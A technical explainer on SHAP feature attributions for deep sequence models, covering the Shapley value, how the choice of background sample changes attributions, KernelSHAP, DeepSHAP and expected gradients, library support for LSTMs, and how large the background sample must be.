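# SHAP Attributions for Deep Sequence Models: The Choice of Background Sample and the Limits of Causal Interpretation

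## What does SHAP compute, and why does it need a background sample?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives every input a signed number, its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and an average prediction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the method from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. Analysts now use SHAP widely on neural networks and tree ensembles, which have too many parameters to read one by one.

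SHAP calculates the average prediction over a background sample, a set of reference inputs that the analyst chooses. The sample also supplies values to replace the features that SHAP removes when calculating their contributions. Changing the sample usually changes the attributions, even though the model and its prediction stay the same. The choice is difficult for deep sequence models, neural networks that predict from a series of past observations, because a time series has quiet and busy periods, and either could serve as the point of comparison.

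### A forecaster as a function of its window

A sequence model makes each prediction from a window, the stretch of past time steps that it takes as input. The lag of an input value is its distance in time steps from the moment the model predicts, so lag 1 is the latest observation and lag 2 the one before it. With one variable and two lags, the whole model is a function of two numbers. Suppose a call centre forecasts next hour's calls, in hundreds, with

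$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the count at lag 1 and $x_2$ the count at lag 2. If the last hour brought 10 and the hour before it 8, the forecast is 6 + 2.4 = 8.4.

Models used in practice have the same form, but with more inputs and an $f$ that is harder to read. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) trained a network on two financial series, stock returns and signed trade volumes (positive when the buyer initiates the trade, negative when the seller does). A window of $p$ trades gives the network $2p$ inputs, which pass through hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. They also fitted a linear autoregression on the same lagged values. The linear model has one coefficient for each cell, meaning one variable at one lag. The network has no such coefficients, because the effect of a return at lag 1 can depend on the volume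 at lag 1 and on everything else in the window. Naviglio and Lillo therefore used Shapley-based attributions and found that the most recent lags contributed most.

### The Shapley value

The rule comes from game theory. It starts with a set of players and a function $v$ that gives the worth of every coalition, or subset of the players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the average amount the player adds to the worth of the group already present when players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely.

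One game in that paper has a landowner, who does not work, and peasants, who own no land. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 6 if one works and 9 if both do. The landowner adds nothing by arriving first, 6 by arriving second, and 9 by arriving last. Each position is equally likely, so the landowner's value is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5. The peasants share the remaining 4 equally.

For $d$ players, the value of player $i$ is

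$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players and $S$ runs over the coalitions that leave $i$ out. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front looks arbitrary until one counts orders of arrival. The members of $S$ can arrive ahead of $i$ in $|S|!$ ways, the others can follow in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways, and there are $d!$ orders altogether. So the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are present when $i$ walks in. With two players there are only two possibilities, arriving first or second, and each has weight ½.

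Four properties make this rule attractive. Efficiency means that the values add up to the worth of the full group, with nothing left over. By symmetry, two players who would add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value. A null player, who adds nothing to any coalition, receives zero. Linearity concerns sums of games: if each coalition's worth is the sum of what it earns in two separate games, each player's value is the sum of the values from those games. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, as Shapley originally did, because the efficiency axiom there also covers null players.)

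No other rule has all four properties, and the proof for two players is short. If players 1 and 2 earn $a$ and $b$ alone and $c$ together, their game is the sum of three simpler games. The first is worth $a$ whenever player 1 is present. Player 2 is a null player in it, so player 1 must get all of $a$. The second is worth $b$ whenever player 2 is present, and player 2 gets all of it for the same reason. The third is worth the surplus $c - a - b$ only when both are present, and by symmetry they split it equally. By linearity, player 1 gets $a + (c-a-b)/2$, which is the average of player 1's contribution when arriving first, $a$, and when arriving second, $c - b$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the same argument for any number of players.

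In SHAP the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction. For the call centre, the players are the two lags; in a larger model they may be single cells, whole time steps or whole variables. The uniqueness proof assumes that the value function $v$ is given, but a neural network does not define a value for every subset of its inputs. An analyst therefore has to construct the worth of "lag 1 without lag 2" before applying the formula.

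### Standing in for absent inputs

As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." Players can be absent from a coalitional game, but a network computes its first layer by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products, and the sum is undefined if an input is blank. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that most models need every feature value to produce a prediction, so any method that removes features needs a convention for what removal means.

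Two alternatives to a background sample look simpler but have drawbacks. The first is to train a separate model for every subset of inputs. Lundberg and Lee list this as an earlier approach, called Shapley regression values. It requires $2^d$ models for $d$ inputs, and the result describes the behavior of all those models together rather than the one being explained. The second is to delete inputs from the window, which is possible with a recurrent network because it processes the window step by step and can accept a shorter one. But deleting lag 1 moves the old lag 2 into the latest position, so the network would treat an older observation as the newest one.

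Setting the absent input to zero is a problematic shortcut because zero is a value like any other. At the call centre, it means an hour with no calls, or an average hour if the analyst has standardised the series first. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting attributions can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. In their example, a linear model with sex as an input, the attribution for being male is 0 under one coding and −10 under the opposite coding, though both versions of the model make identical predictions.

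The background sample replaces that single value with a set of real ones. Each member is a reference sequence, a complete input window. To find the worth of a coalition, SHAP keeps the observed values of the inputs in the coalition, copies the remaining values from a reference sequence, and runs the network on the composite window. It repeats this for every reference sequence and averages the outputs:

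$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the observed values that are kept, $Z$ is a reference sequence drawn from the background sample, and $Z_{\text{rest}}$ holds its values for the other inputs. This is the interventional, or marginal, value function, in which $Z$ is drawn without regard to $x_S$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, which fills in the other inputs with values that are likely given $x_S$, but used the interventional form as an approximation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most commonly used software computes the interventional form.

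The two extreme coalitions matter most for reading the result. When every input is present, $v$ is simply the prediction $f(x)$. When every input is absent, the composite window is the reference sequence itself, and $v$ is the model's average output over the background sample. That average is the baseline. Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, then becomes

$$f(x) = \text{baseline} + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d$$

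So an attribution is a share of the difference between this prediction and the baseline, not of the prediction itself. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes the background as a set of representative data points. This is the usual phrase, but it doesn't specify what the points should represent.

### One forecast against two backgrounds

The call-centre forecast of 8.4 for the window (10, 8) shows how much SHAP values depend on the background sample. The first background sample comes from a quiet period and has three reference sequences: (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3). Their mean is 4 at both lags. The model's outputs for these sequences are 3.3, 3.6 and 3.9, so the baseline is 3.6.

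When lag 1 stays at its observed value of 10 and lag 2 comes from the reference sequences, the composite windows are (10, 5), (10, 4) and (10, 3). Their outputs are 7.5, 7.2 and 6.9, so the coalition's value is the average, 7.2. Keeping only lag 2 at its observed value of 8 gives (3, 8), (4, 8) and (5, 8), whose outputs average 4.8. The table compares these values with those for a background sample from a busy period with a mean of 10 at both lags.

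| | Quiet background (mean 4) | Busy background (mean 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both lags absent (baseline) | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Only lag 1 present | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Only lag 2 present | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Both lags present (prediction) | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Attribution of lag 1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Attribution of lag 2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Against the quiet background, lag 1 adds 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6 if it is added first and 8.4 − 4.8 = 3.6 if it is added second. Lag 2 adds 1.2 in either order. Adding both contributions to the baseline of 3.6 gives 3.6 + 3.6 + 1.2 = 8.4. Against the busy background, the baseline is 9.0, lag 1 adds nothing in either order, and lag 2 subtracts 0.6, which gives 9.0 + 0 − 0.6 = 8.4.

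Both accounts are correct, but they compare the forecast with different baselines. The forecast is higher than on a quiet day, and the last hour accounts for three quarters of that difference. It is slightly lower than on a typical busy day because the hour before last was a little slack. In the busy-day comparison, the zero for lag 1 means that the last hour was exactly as busy as the average reference hour. The model still uses the last hour, which has the larger of the two coefficients. For any background sample, the attributions and that sample's baseline add up to the prediction, so the sum can't be used to decide which background is better.

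The pattern in the table holds for all linear models. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the background mean of input $j$. Averaging over the reference sequences turns every absent input into its mean:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mu_j$$

When input $i$ joins, the term $\beta_i \mu_i$ gives way to $\beta_i x_i$ and all the other terms stay put. The change is the same whichever inputs are already present, and since the Shapley weights add up to 1, their weighted average is that same change:

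$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The attribution is the coefficient times the deviation from the background mean. The derivation does not assume independent inputs, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for the interventional value function. The baseline is $b + \sum_j \beta_j \mu_j$, the model's output at the mean. Lundberg and Lee give it as $b$ alone, but $b$ plus the attributions equals the model's output only if the mean terms sum to zero, for instance because all the means are zero. In the quiet example, that sum would be 4.8, while the forecast is 8.4.

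A linear model thus uses only the means of the background sample, and any other quiet sample averaging 4 at both lags would have produced the same attributions. For networks, the means are generally not enough. Sarpong and Commey use the product $f = x_1 x_2$ as a running example. For the window (1, 1), a single reference sequence (0, 0) gives each input ½, because the product is 0 unless both inputs come from the window. With (2, 2) as the only reference, each input gets −1.5. A background sample holding both sequences gives the average of the two results, −0.5 each, with a baseline of 2. Replacing the pair with its mean, (1, 1), makes both attributions zero, since the reference is then the same as the window.

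Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the averaging in this example holds in general. An interventional attribution equals the mean of the attributions computed against each reference separately. For a nonlinear model, a single average sequence is therefore no substitute for the set of references, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) argue in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. The mean can also hide large positive and negative attributions that cancel. For example, Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 rentals from a model of hourly bicycle rentals and found a mean attribution of only 3 for hour of day, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet hour of day had the largest attribution in absolute value against more than 60% of the individual references.

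### Noise in the estimate and a change of target

Analysts rarely use every available window as a reference sequence, because each one adds another run of the network for every coalition. They draw a subset instead, and the attributions vary somewhat from draw to draw because of sampling error. For the two-lag forecaster, if quiet-period counts have a standard deviation of 2 and the analyst draws $K$ reference sequences independently, the attribution of lag 1 has a standard error of $0.6 \times 2/\sqrt{K}$. With 25 sequences the standard error is 0.24, so most draws give an attribution between about 3.1 and 4.1. With 400 it falls to 0.06, and most draws give an attribution close to 3.6.

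The same logic gives an error bar for any model. Since the attribution is a mean of single-reference attributions, its 95% confidence interval is that mean plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{K}$. On the bicycle data, Merrick and Taly drew 100 references and got an attribution of −10 for the hour of day, with an interval from −36 to 15, which was too wide to determine the sign. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

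Switching from the quiet to the busy background at the call centre changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. The attribution of lag 1 moves from 3.6 to 0, and adding more quiet windows would not bring it to 0, because larger quiet samples converge on 3.6. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) formally treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution. Merrick and Taly isolate the effect with a toy hiring model that recommends men and nobody else. They computed its attributions exactly, so there is no sampling error. For a male applicant, being male gets an attribution of 0.10 when the references follow an applicant pool that is 90% male, and 0.50 when they are spread evenly over the possible inputs.

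Changing the background sample can change the order of features in an explanation as well as the size of their attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a network's estimate of fifteen-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for much of the result when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity mattered far more because he was active for his age group. In a loan model, Merrick and Taly found that a rejected applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had attributions of about zero when the references were all applications, and 0.02 to 0.03 when they were only accepted applications. The confidence intervals were within ±0.001, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

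Stable results are therefore weak evidence of a good background sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared random draws of 100 training rows with 100 cluster centres from K-means, an algorithm that condenses a dataset into a few typical points. The cluster centres gave much more consistent attributions from run to run, but condensing the data also changed the quantity being estimated. For a decision tree for credit risk, the top three features differed from those in explanations using the full training data by more than a preset threshold in 89% of comparisons for K-means and 6% for random rows. Hwang and colleagues treat the background distribution as part of what SHAP estimates. They call the gap a divergence from the full-data reference because a condensed background has exact Shapley values of its own.

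The choice of rows does not always matter much. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training set and the full dataset as having a negligible effect while their distributions stay aligned, and identifies a substantial shift between them as the main risk. That is right for two random draws from the same population. With a time series, alignment is easier to lose than it looks, because windows from a quiet month and a busy month can differ as much as the two columns of the table even when both come from the training set.

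## How do SHAP algorithms for neural networks use the background sample?

The call-centre forecaster has two lags and therefore four coalitions, few enough to work through by hand. Each additional input doubles the number. A window with $T$ lags of $M$ variables has $TM$ cells, and if each cell is a player, there are $2^{TM}$ coalitions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, computed SHAP values over 100 lags for networks that forecast stock volatility. One variable at 100 lags gives about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ coalitions. Evaluating a million of them per second would take about 40 quadrillion years, even with a single reference sequence. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explained a network whose input is a two-second recording of brain activity from 19 channels at 400 time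 points. This input has 7,600 cells, so the number of coalitions has 2,288 digits.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey of the algorithms. A cleverer formula is therefore unlikely to make exact calculation practical, so software approximates the values. KernelSHAP runs the network on a sample of the coalitions, while DeepSHAP and expected gradients work backwards through the network's layers. All three use the background sample, but at different points in the calculation, so they differ in how much computation they need and in the errors they make.

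### A gate with two reference sequences

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) use gates to control what information they retain. A gate is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal. In this example, $f = ab$, where $a$ is the gate and $b$ is the signal, and we ignore the usual range to keep the arithmetic simple. The input is (3, 3), and the background sample contains two references, (0, 0) and (2, 2).

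| | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (2, 2) | Average of the two | Mean reference (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both absent (baseline) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Only $a$ present | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Only $b$ present | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both present (prediction) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Attribution of each input | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

Averaging over the references gives each input an attribution of 3.5, with a baseline of 2. Replacing the references with their mean gives each input 4, with a baseline of 1. The two calculations differ only when both inputs are absent, where the average of the products is 2 and the product of the averages is 1. The difference is the covariance of $a$ and $b$ in the background sample, which shifts each attribution by half its value. A network whose gate tends to open when the signal is large will have such a covariance.

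### KernelSHAP

The most direct shortcut is to average each player's contribution over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them, which gives an estimate that is right on average. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in the paper that named SHAP. It reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model by estimating all the attributions in one regression.

Each coalition is a data point in this regression. The outcome is the coalition's value $v(S)$, and the explanatory variables are $d$ indicators, with $z_i = 1$ if player $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. KernelSHAP fits

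$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

by weighted least squares, and gives a coalition of $s$ players the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every coalition included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must match both exactly. This means that $\phi_0$ equals the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

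For the gate, the two attributions must add up to 9 − 2 = 7. The remaining coalitions, $a$ alone and $b$ alone, have equal weights and equal values, so the best fit is 3.5 each. The fitted equation then gives 5.5 for each of those coalitions instead of the true 3, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce a product. The coefficients are still the exact Shapley values.

With more players, KernelSHAP samples coalitions and gives the most weight to those that are nearly empty or nearly full. If coalitions of 100 lags are drawn in proportion to these weights, about a fifth have exactly one lag present or exactly one absent. These coalitions are informative because they show what a lag does alone and what it adds to all the others.

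KernelSHAP uses the whole background sample each time it evaluates a coalition. With $n$ coalitions and $K$ references, the network processes $nK$ composite windows, so doubling the background doubles the number of network runs. Longer windows also require more coalitions, because KernelSHAP fits a regression with one coefficient per cell and, without regularisation, needs roughly as many coalitions as coefficients. For the EEG network, with 7,600 cells and 100 references, this means at least about 760,000 runs per explained window.

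The total is exact by construction, while the individual attributions have random error that shrinks as the number of coalitions grows. Systematic error is small. According to Chen and colleagues, one version of the estimator is provably unbiased, and the original's bias approaches zero as more coalitions are sampled. This holds only if KernelSHAP averages over the references. Lundberg and Lee also list a variant that needs less computation because it fills absent inputs with their means, which is valid for linear models. For the gate, this variant returns 4 regardless of how many coalitions are sampled.

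### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method that explains a network's output relative to one reference input (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*). DeepLIFT runs the network on both the window and the reference, recording every neuron's activation each time. It then works backward from the output, dividing each neuron's difference from its reference activation among the neurons that feed it.

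It does this with multipliers. If a change $\Delta x$ in one neuron contributes $C$ to the change in a later neuron, the multiplier is $m = C/\Delta x$. This resembles a derivative, but measures the slope over the whole distance from the reference. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do in the chain rule:

$$m_{x \to z} = \sum_j m_{x \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

where the $y_j$ are the neurons between $x$ and $z$. One backward pass therefore yields a multiplier for every cell in the window, and the cell's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

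Most of the multipliers come from two rules. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function with a single input, such as sigmoid, tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input.

Suppose the call centre sends any calls above 700 an hour to an overflow team, and a model predicts the overflow in hundreds:

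$$y = \max(0,\; 0.6\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 7)$$

The weighted sum is the forecast from the earlier example. It rises by 4.8 from the reference (4, 4) to the window (10, 8), with lag 1 contributing 3.6 and lag 2 contributing 1.2. The overflow rises from 0 to 1.4, so the Rescale multiplier is 1.4/4.8, or about 0.29. Multiplying each lag's contribution by it gives attributions of 1.05 for lag 1 and 0.35 for lag 2.

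The exact Shapley values are different. With only lag 1 present, the weighted sum is 7.2 and the overflow is 0.2. With only lag 2 present, the sum is 4.8 and there is no overflow. Lag 1 therefore gets (0.2 + 1.4)/2 = 0.8 and lag 2 gets (0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.6. Rescale gives lag 2 too little because it divides the overflow in the same proportions as the weighted sum, whereas lag 2 adds nothing to the overflow alone and 1.2 once lag 1 has pushed the sum past the threshold. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes Rescale as finding the exact Shapley value for the activation function, then passing it back as though the rest were linear. A refinement called RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions separately, but it makes no difference here because both lags push the sum upwards.

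The original 2017 version of Deep SHAP used the average input as its only reference. The 2019 paper corrected this by computing attributions against each reference sequence and averaging the results. For the gate, this gives 3.5 instead of 4.

Chen and colleagues also showed that a single fixed reference can bias attributions for an image classifier. With an all-black reference, dark parts of the image received little attribution. Using 1,000 random training images as references removed the bias. The bias arises because the last step of DeepLIFT multiplies the difference between an input and its reference by a multiplier, so an input equal to its reference gets zero attribution whatever the multiplier. Similarly, if an analyst standardises a time series of traffic and uses zeros as the reference, every hour of average traffic gets zero attribution.

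According to SHAP's documentation, the computation required by DeepExplainer, the library's version of DeepSHAP, grows linearly with the number of background samples. SHAP's *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification* explains a network that classifies film reviews. It uses the first 100 training sequences as the background, and each explanation takes two runs per reference, or 200 in total. The number of runs does not depend on the number of cells, which is a major advantage of DeepSHAP for long windows.

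For a fixed background sample, DeepSHAP returns the same attributions every time. Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that these attributions sum to the correct total at every layer, provided that the rule for each component preserves that total. The division among inputs is approximate unless the network is linear, and a larger background sample does not make it exact. Two networks that compute identical outputs can also receive different attributions if their internal layers differ.

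The 2019 paper includes a test with an LSTM whose outputs fed a tree ensemble. Chen and colleagues used 20 cluster centres as the background, revealed inputs to the model in order of their attributions, and tracked how quickly its accuracy recovered. DeepSHAP did slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, and they suspect that noise worsened KernelSHAP's result. This is encouraging but limited evidence for recurrent networks, because the data were simulated and the target was a linear function of the 60 inputs. A well-trained model would therefore be close to linear, and DeepSHAP's approximation is exact for linear models.

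### Expected gradients

Expected gradients uses ordinary derivatives, taken at points between a reference sequence and the window. It extends integrated gradients, a method that moves from one reference $z$ to the window $x$ in a straight line and adds up each input's effect along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x, z) = (x_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z + \alpha(x - z)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

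Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average this quantity over a background sample. To estimate the average, they repeatedly draw a random reference sequence and a random value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the derivative at that point on the path by $x_i - z_i$. The attribution is the mean of these products. The SHAP library offers the method as GradientExplainer.

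For the gate, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$. On the path from (0, 0), $b$ averages 1.5 while $a$ changes by 3, which gives 4.5. On the path from (2, 2), $b$ averages 2.5 while $a$ changes by 1, which gives 2.5. The mean is 3.5, the same as the Shapley value.

This agreement does not hold for every function. In the overflow model, both derivatives are zero until the weighted sum passes 7, which happens over the last 1.4/4.8 of the path from (4, 4). The attributions are 1.05 and 0.35, as with Rescale, and drawing more samples will not bring them to SHAP's 0.8 and 0.6. Integrated gradients estimates the Aumann–Shapley value, in which all players join gradually and at the same rate instead of one at a time. Chen and colleagues (2019) consider this a drawback because SHAP uses a different definition. Erion and colleagues judge the method by its own axioms, one of which requires networks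 with identical outputs to get identical attributions. DeepSHAP does not guarantee this. Either definition is defensible, but an analyst who reports expected gradients as SHAP values should know that the two can differ by more than sampling error.

The number of gradient evaluations in expected gradients depends on the number of draws, not the size of the background sample. Erion and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients with one reference, which would mean 2,000 to 30,000 for a background of 100. Expected gradients can spread a few hundred draws over a background of any size, but sampling adds random error. For the gate, single draws have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so 100 draws give each attribution a standard error of about 0.21. The attributions' total is also inexact until the number of draws is large, unlike the totals from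 KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP.

Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features, mostly by small margins. The table compares expected gradients with the other two methods.

| | KernelSHAP | DeepSHAP | Expected gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role of a reference sequence | Fills in absent inputs | Sets each neuron's reference activation | Starts a path to the window |
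| Work with $K$ references | $nK$ runs for $n$ coalitions | About $2K$ runs | $n$ gradient evaluations for $n$ draws, whatever $K$ is |
| Random error for a fixed background | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overflow attributions without sampling error (exact: 0.8 and 0.6) | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.05 and 0.35 | 1.05 and 0.35 |

### Gates, attention and normalisation

The backward rules of DeepSHAP suit networks built from weighted sums and one-input activation functions. An LSTM also multiplies. At each time step $t$ it updates its memory $c_t$ and its output $h_t$ by

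$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates and $g_t$ is new information. That makes three products per step, or 300 for a window of 100 lags. In each product both factors may differ from their reference values, and the Rescale rule covers only functions of one input. Shrikumar and colleagues listed recurrent networks as an open question.

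If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative of $ab$, the multiplier for $a$ is the observed value of $b$, which is 3. The attribution of $a$ is then 9 against the reference (0, 0) and 3 against (2, 2), or 6 on average. The attribution of $b$ is also 6, so the total is 12 instead of the correct 7. A better rule uses the average of $b$'s observed and reference values as the multiplier. The attributions of $a$ against the two references are then 4.5 and 2.5, which are the exact Shapley values for a product on its own.

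Inside an LSTM that rule is still an approximation, because the gate and the signal depend on the same earlier inputs and the backward pass treats those dependencies as linear. The errors may also be uneven across lags, because an observation at lag 100 passes through a hundred memory updates on its way to the output, while one at lag 1 passes through only one. Uneven errors could distort a lag profile, which summarizes how much attribution falls on each lag.

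Attention layers, the main component of transformers, raise similar difficulties. They compute a weighted average of information from different time steps. The weights come from products of activations, followed by a softmax. The softmax is not a one-input function either, because it makes the weights add up to 1, so raising the score of one time step lowers the weights of all the others.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation. With two activations, it turns (0, 1) into (−1, 1) and (5, 1) into (1, −1). Changing the first activation from 0 to 5 reverses both outputs, but the derivative at (5, 1) is zero because (6, 1) also gives (1, −1). A backward pass that falls back on the local derivative would therefore attribute nothing to that change. Batch normalisation avoids this problem at prediction time because it applies a fixed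 scale and shift. Batch normalisation and dropout behave differently in training mode, so SHAP's documentation warns that the model must not be in that mode when it is explained.

KernelSHAP avoids these problems because it only runs the network forwards. Expected gradients needs derivatives, which standard software computes for gates, attention and normalisation. Another option is to choose a simpler network. Naviglio and Lillo preferred a feed-forward network on lagged inputs to sequence-specific architectures partly because it is easier to analyse with Shapley values.

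### What the software supports

Developers and users have reported problems with LSTMs in DeepExplainer, although the film-review example suggests that it handles them without trouble. In the GitHub pull request *WIP: Fix tf lstm*, a SHAP contributor called the failure of recurrent layers in TensorFlow a longstanding issue. As of June 2024, the proposed fix worked for LSTM and two other recurrent layers in networks where each layer feeds only the next, but not yet in networks that join several inputs. In *AttributeError*, a user reports that DeepExplainer stopped with an error at the LSTM layer of a network that reads 90 time steps of 8 variables.

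In PyTorch, the difficulty lies in how the explainer traces back through the network. The developer gabrieltseng explained in a pull request that it follows PyTorch's modules, the named building blocks of a model, instead of the full record of operations, and works when modules contain every operation. A multiplication written directly in the model's code has no module to attach a rule to. PyTorch's built-in LSTM is a single module that contains all its gates.

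The tools also differ in how they set the background. DeepExplainer requires the analyst to supply one, and its documentation suggests 100 or 1,000 random samples. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.deep_explainer module*, a wrapper around DeepExplainer, sets the number of clusters to 10 by default, so an analyst who passes in thousands of windows may end up comparing against ten cluster centres. Captum, a PyTorch library for explaining models, has long used all zeros in its plain DeepLIFT function when the analyst gives no reference, while its SHAP variants take a set of references. The all-zeros default matters to forecasters because other packages build on Captum, including the neuralforecast library, as Nixtla's *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models* describes.

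### The additivity check

By default, DeepExplainer checks that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which helps catch layers it mishandles. For example, the check fails if the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative for a gate and the attributions add up to 12 instead of 7.

Passing the check shows only that the total is right. Exact attributions have the right total for any background, so they pass whether the background is a set of references or the mean of that set. Both divisions of the overflow also pass. Shrikumar and colleagues give a starker example, a small network that returns the lesser of two inputs, with zero as the reference for both. If the inputs are 3 and 5, Rescale gives all 3 units to the smaller input and nothing to the larger. The exact attributions are 1.5 each, which RevealCancel recovers.

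SHAP attributions should sum to the difference between the model's output for the explained input and its average output over the background sample. Checking this would tell us nothing about KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the sum to match. For expected gradients, a mismatch mostly reflects too few random draws.

Some projects disable the check. Flow Forecast's *Source code for flood_forecast.explain_model_output*, part of a deep-learning library for time series, calls DeepExplainer with the check disabled. It also passes the same data as the background and as the windows to explain, so it compares each window with a set that includes that window. If the set held only one window, every attribution would be zero. Developers of another project wrote on GitHub that disabling the check removes the error but might leave inaccurate SHAP values. A failed check on a recurrent network is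 good reason to change the method, because the attributions do not even add up to the right total.

Comparing DeepSHAP with other kinds of explanation can suggest that its approximations are inaccurate but seldom confirms it. On the EEG network, Šarčević and Frid found that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods largely agreed with one another, while DeepSHAP gave distinctly different attributions. Those methods define importance differently, so the disagreement could come from DeepSHAP's approximations or from the definitions. KernelSHAP is a better comparison because it estimates the same Shapley values. If an analyst runs both on a few windows with the same reference sequences, any gap larger than KernelSHAP's random error is due to DeepSHAP's backward rules.

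## How large must the background sample be?

Each extra reference sequence adds computation in KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, so analysts want the smallest background sample that gives reliable attributions. According to SHAP's documentation, 100 references give a good estimate of the model's expected output, which is the baseline, and 1,000 give a very good one. But analysts mostly report attributions and their order, and the number of references these require depends on the model, how similar the references are, and how close together the attributions are.

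### Independent references

In a linear model, the attribution of input $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The observed value $x_i$ is fixed, so all the sampling error comes from estimating the mean $\mu_i$. If the analyst draws $K$ independent references and input $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in the population they come from, their mean has variance $\sigma_i^2/K$. Multiplying by the coefficient gives the attribution's standard error:

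$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

For lag 1 of the call-centre model in the quiet period, this is 1.2/√K, or 0.12 with 100 references. To bring it down to 0.05, the analyst needs (1.2/0.05)² = 576 references. Ten times as many references reduce the standard error by a factor of about 3.2 and the variance by a factor of ten. (SHAP's documentation gives 1/√K as the rate for the variance, but that is the rate for the standard error.)

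The formula does not include the observed value, so in a linear model a given background sample shifts the attribution of lag 1 by the same amount in every window. If the background mean is 0.2 too high, the attribution is 0.12 too low for every forecast, and averaging over thousands of forecasts does not remove the error.

Mean absolute attributions over many windows are much less sensitive to the background sample than individual attributions are. Suppose the explained windows follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the background population. With 100 references, the background mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. This error shifts each attribution by about an eighth of the average attribution's size, but it raises the mean absolute attribution by only 0.5%, because the increases for some windows nearly cancel the decreases for others.

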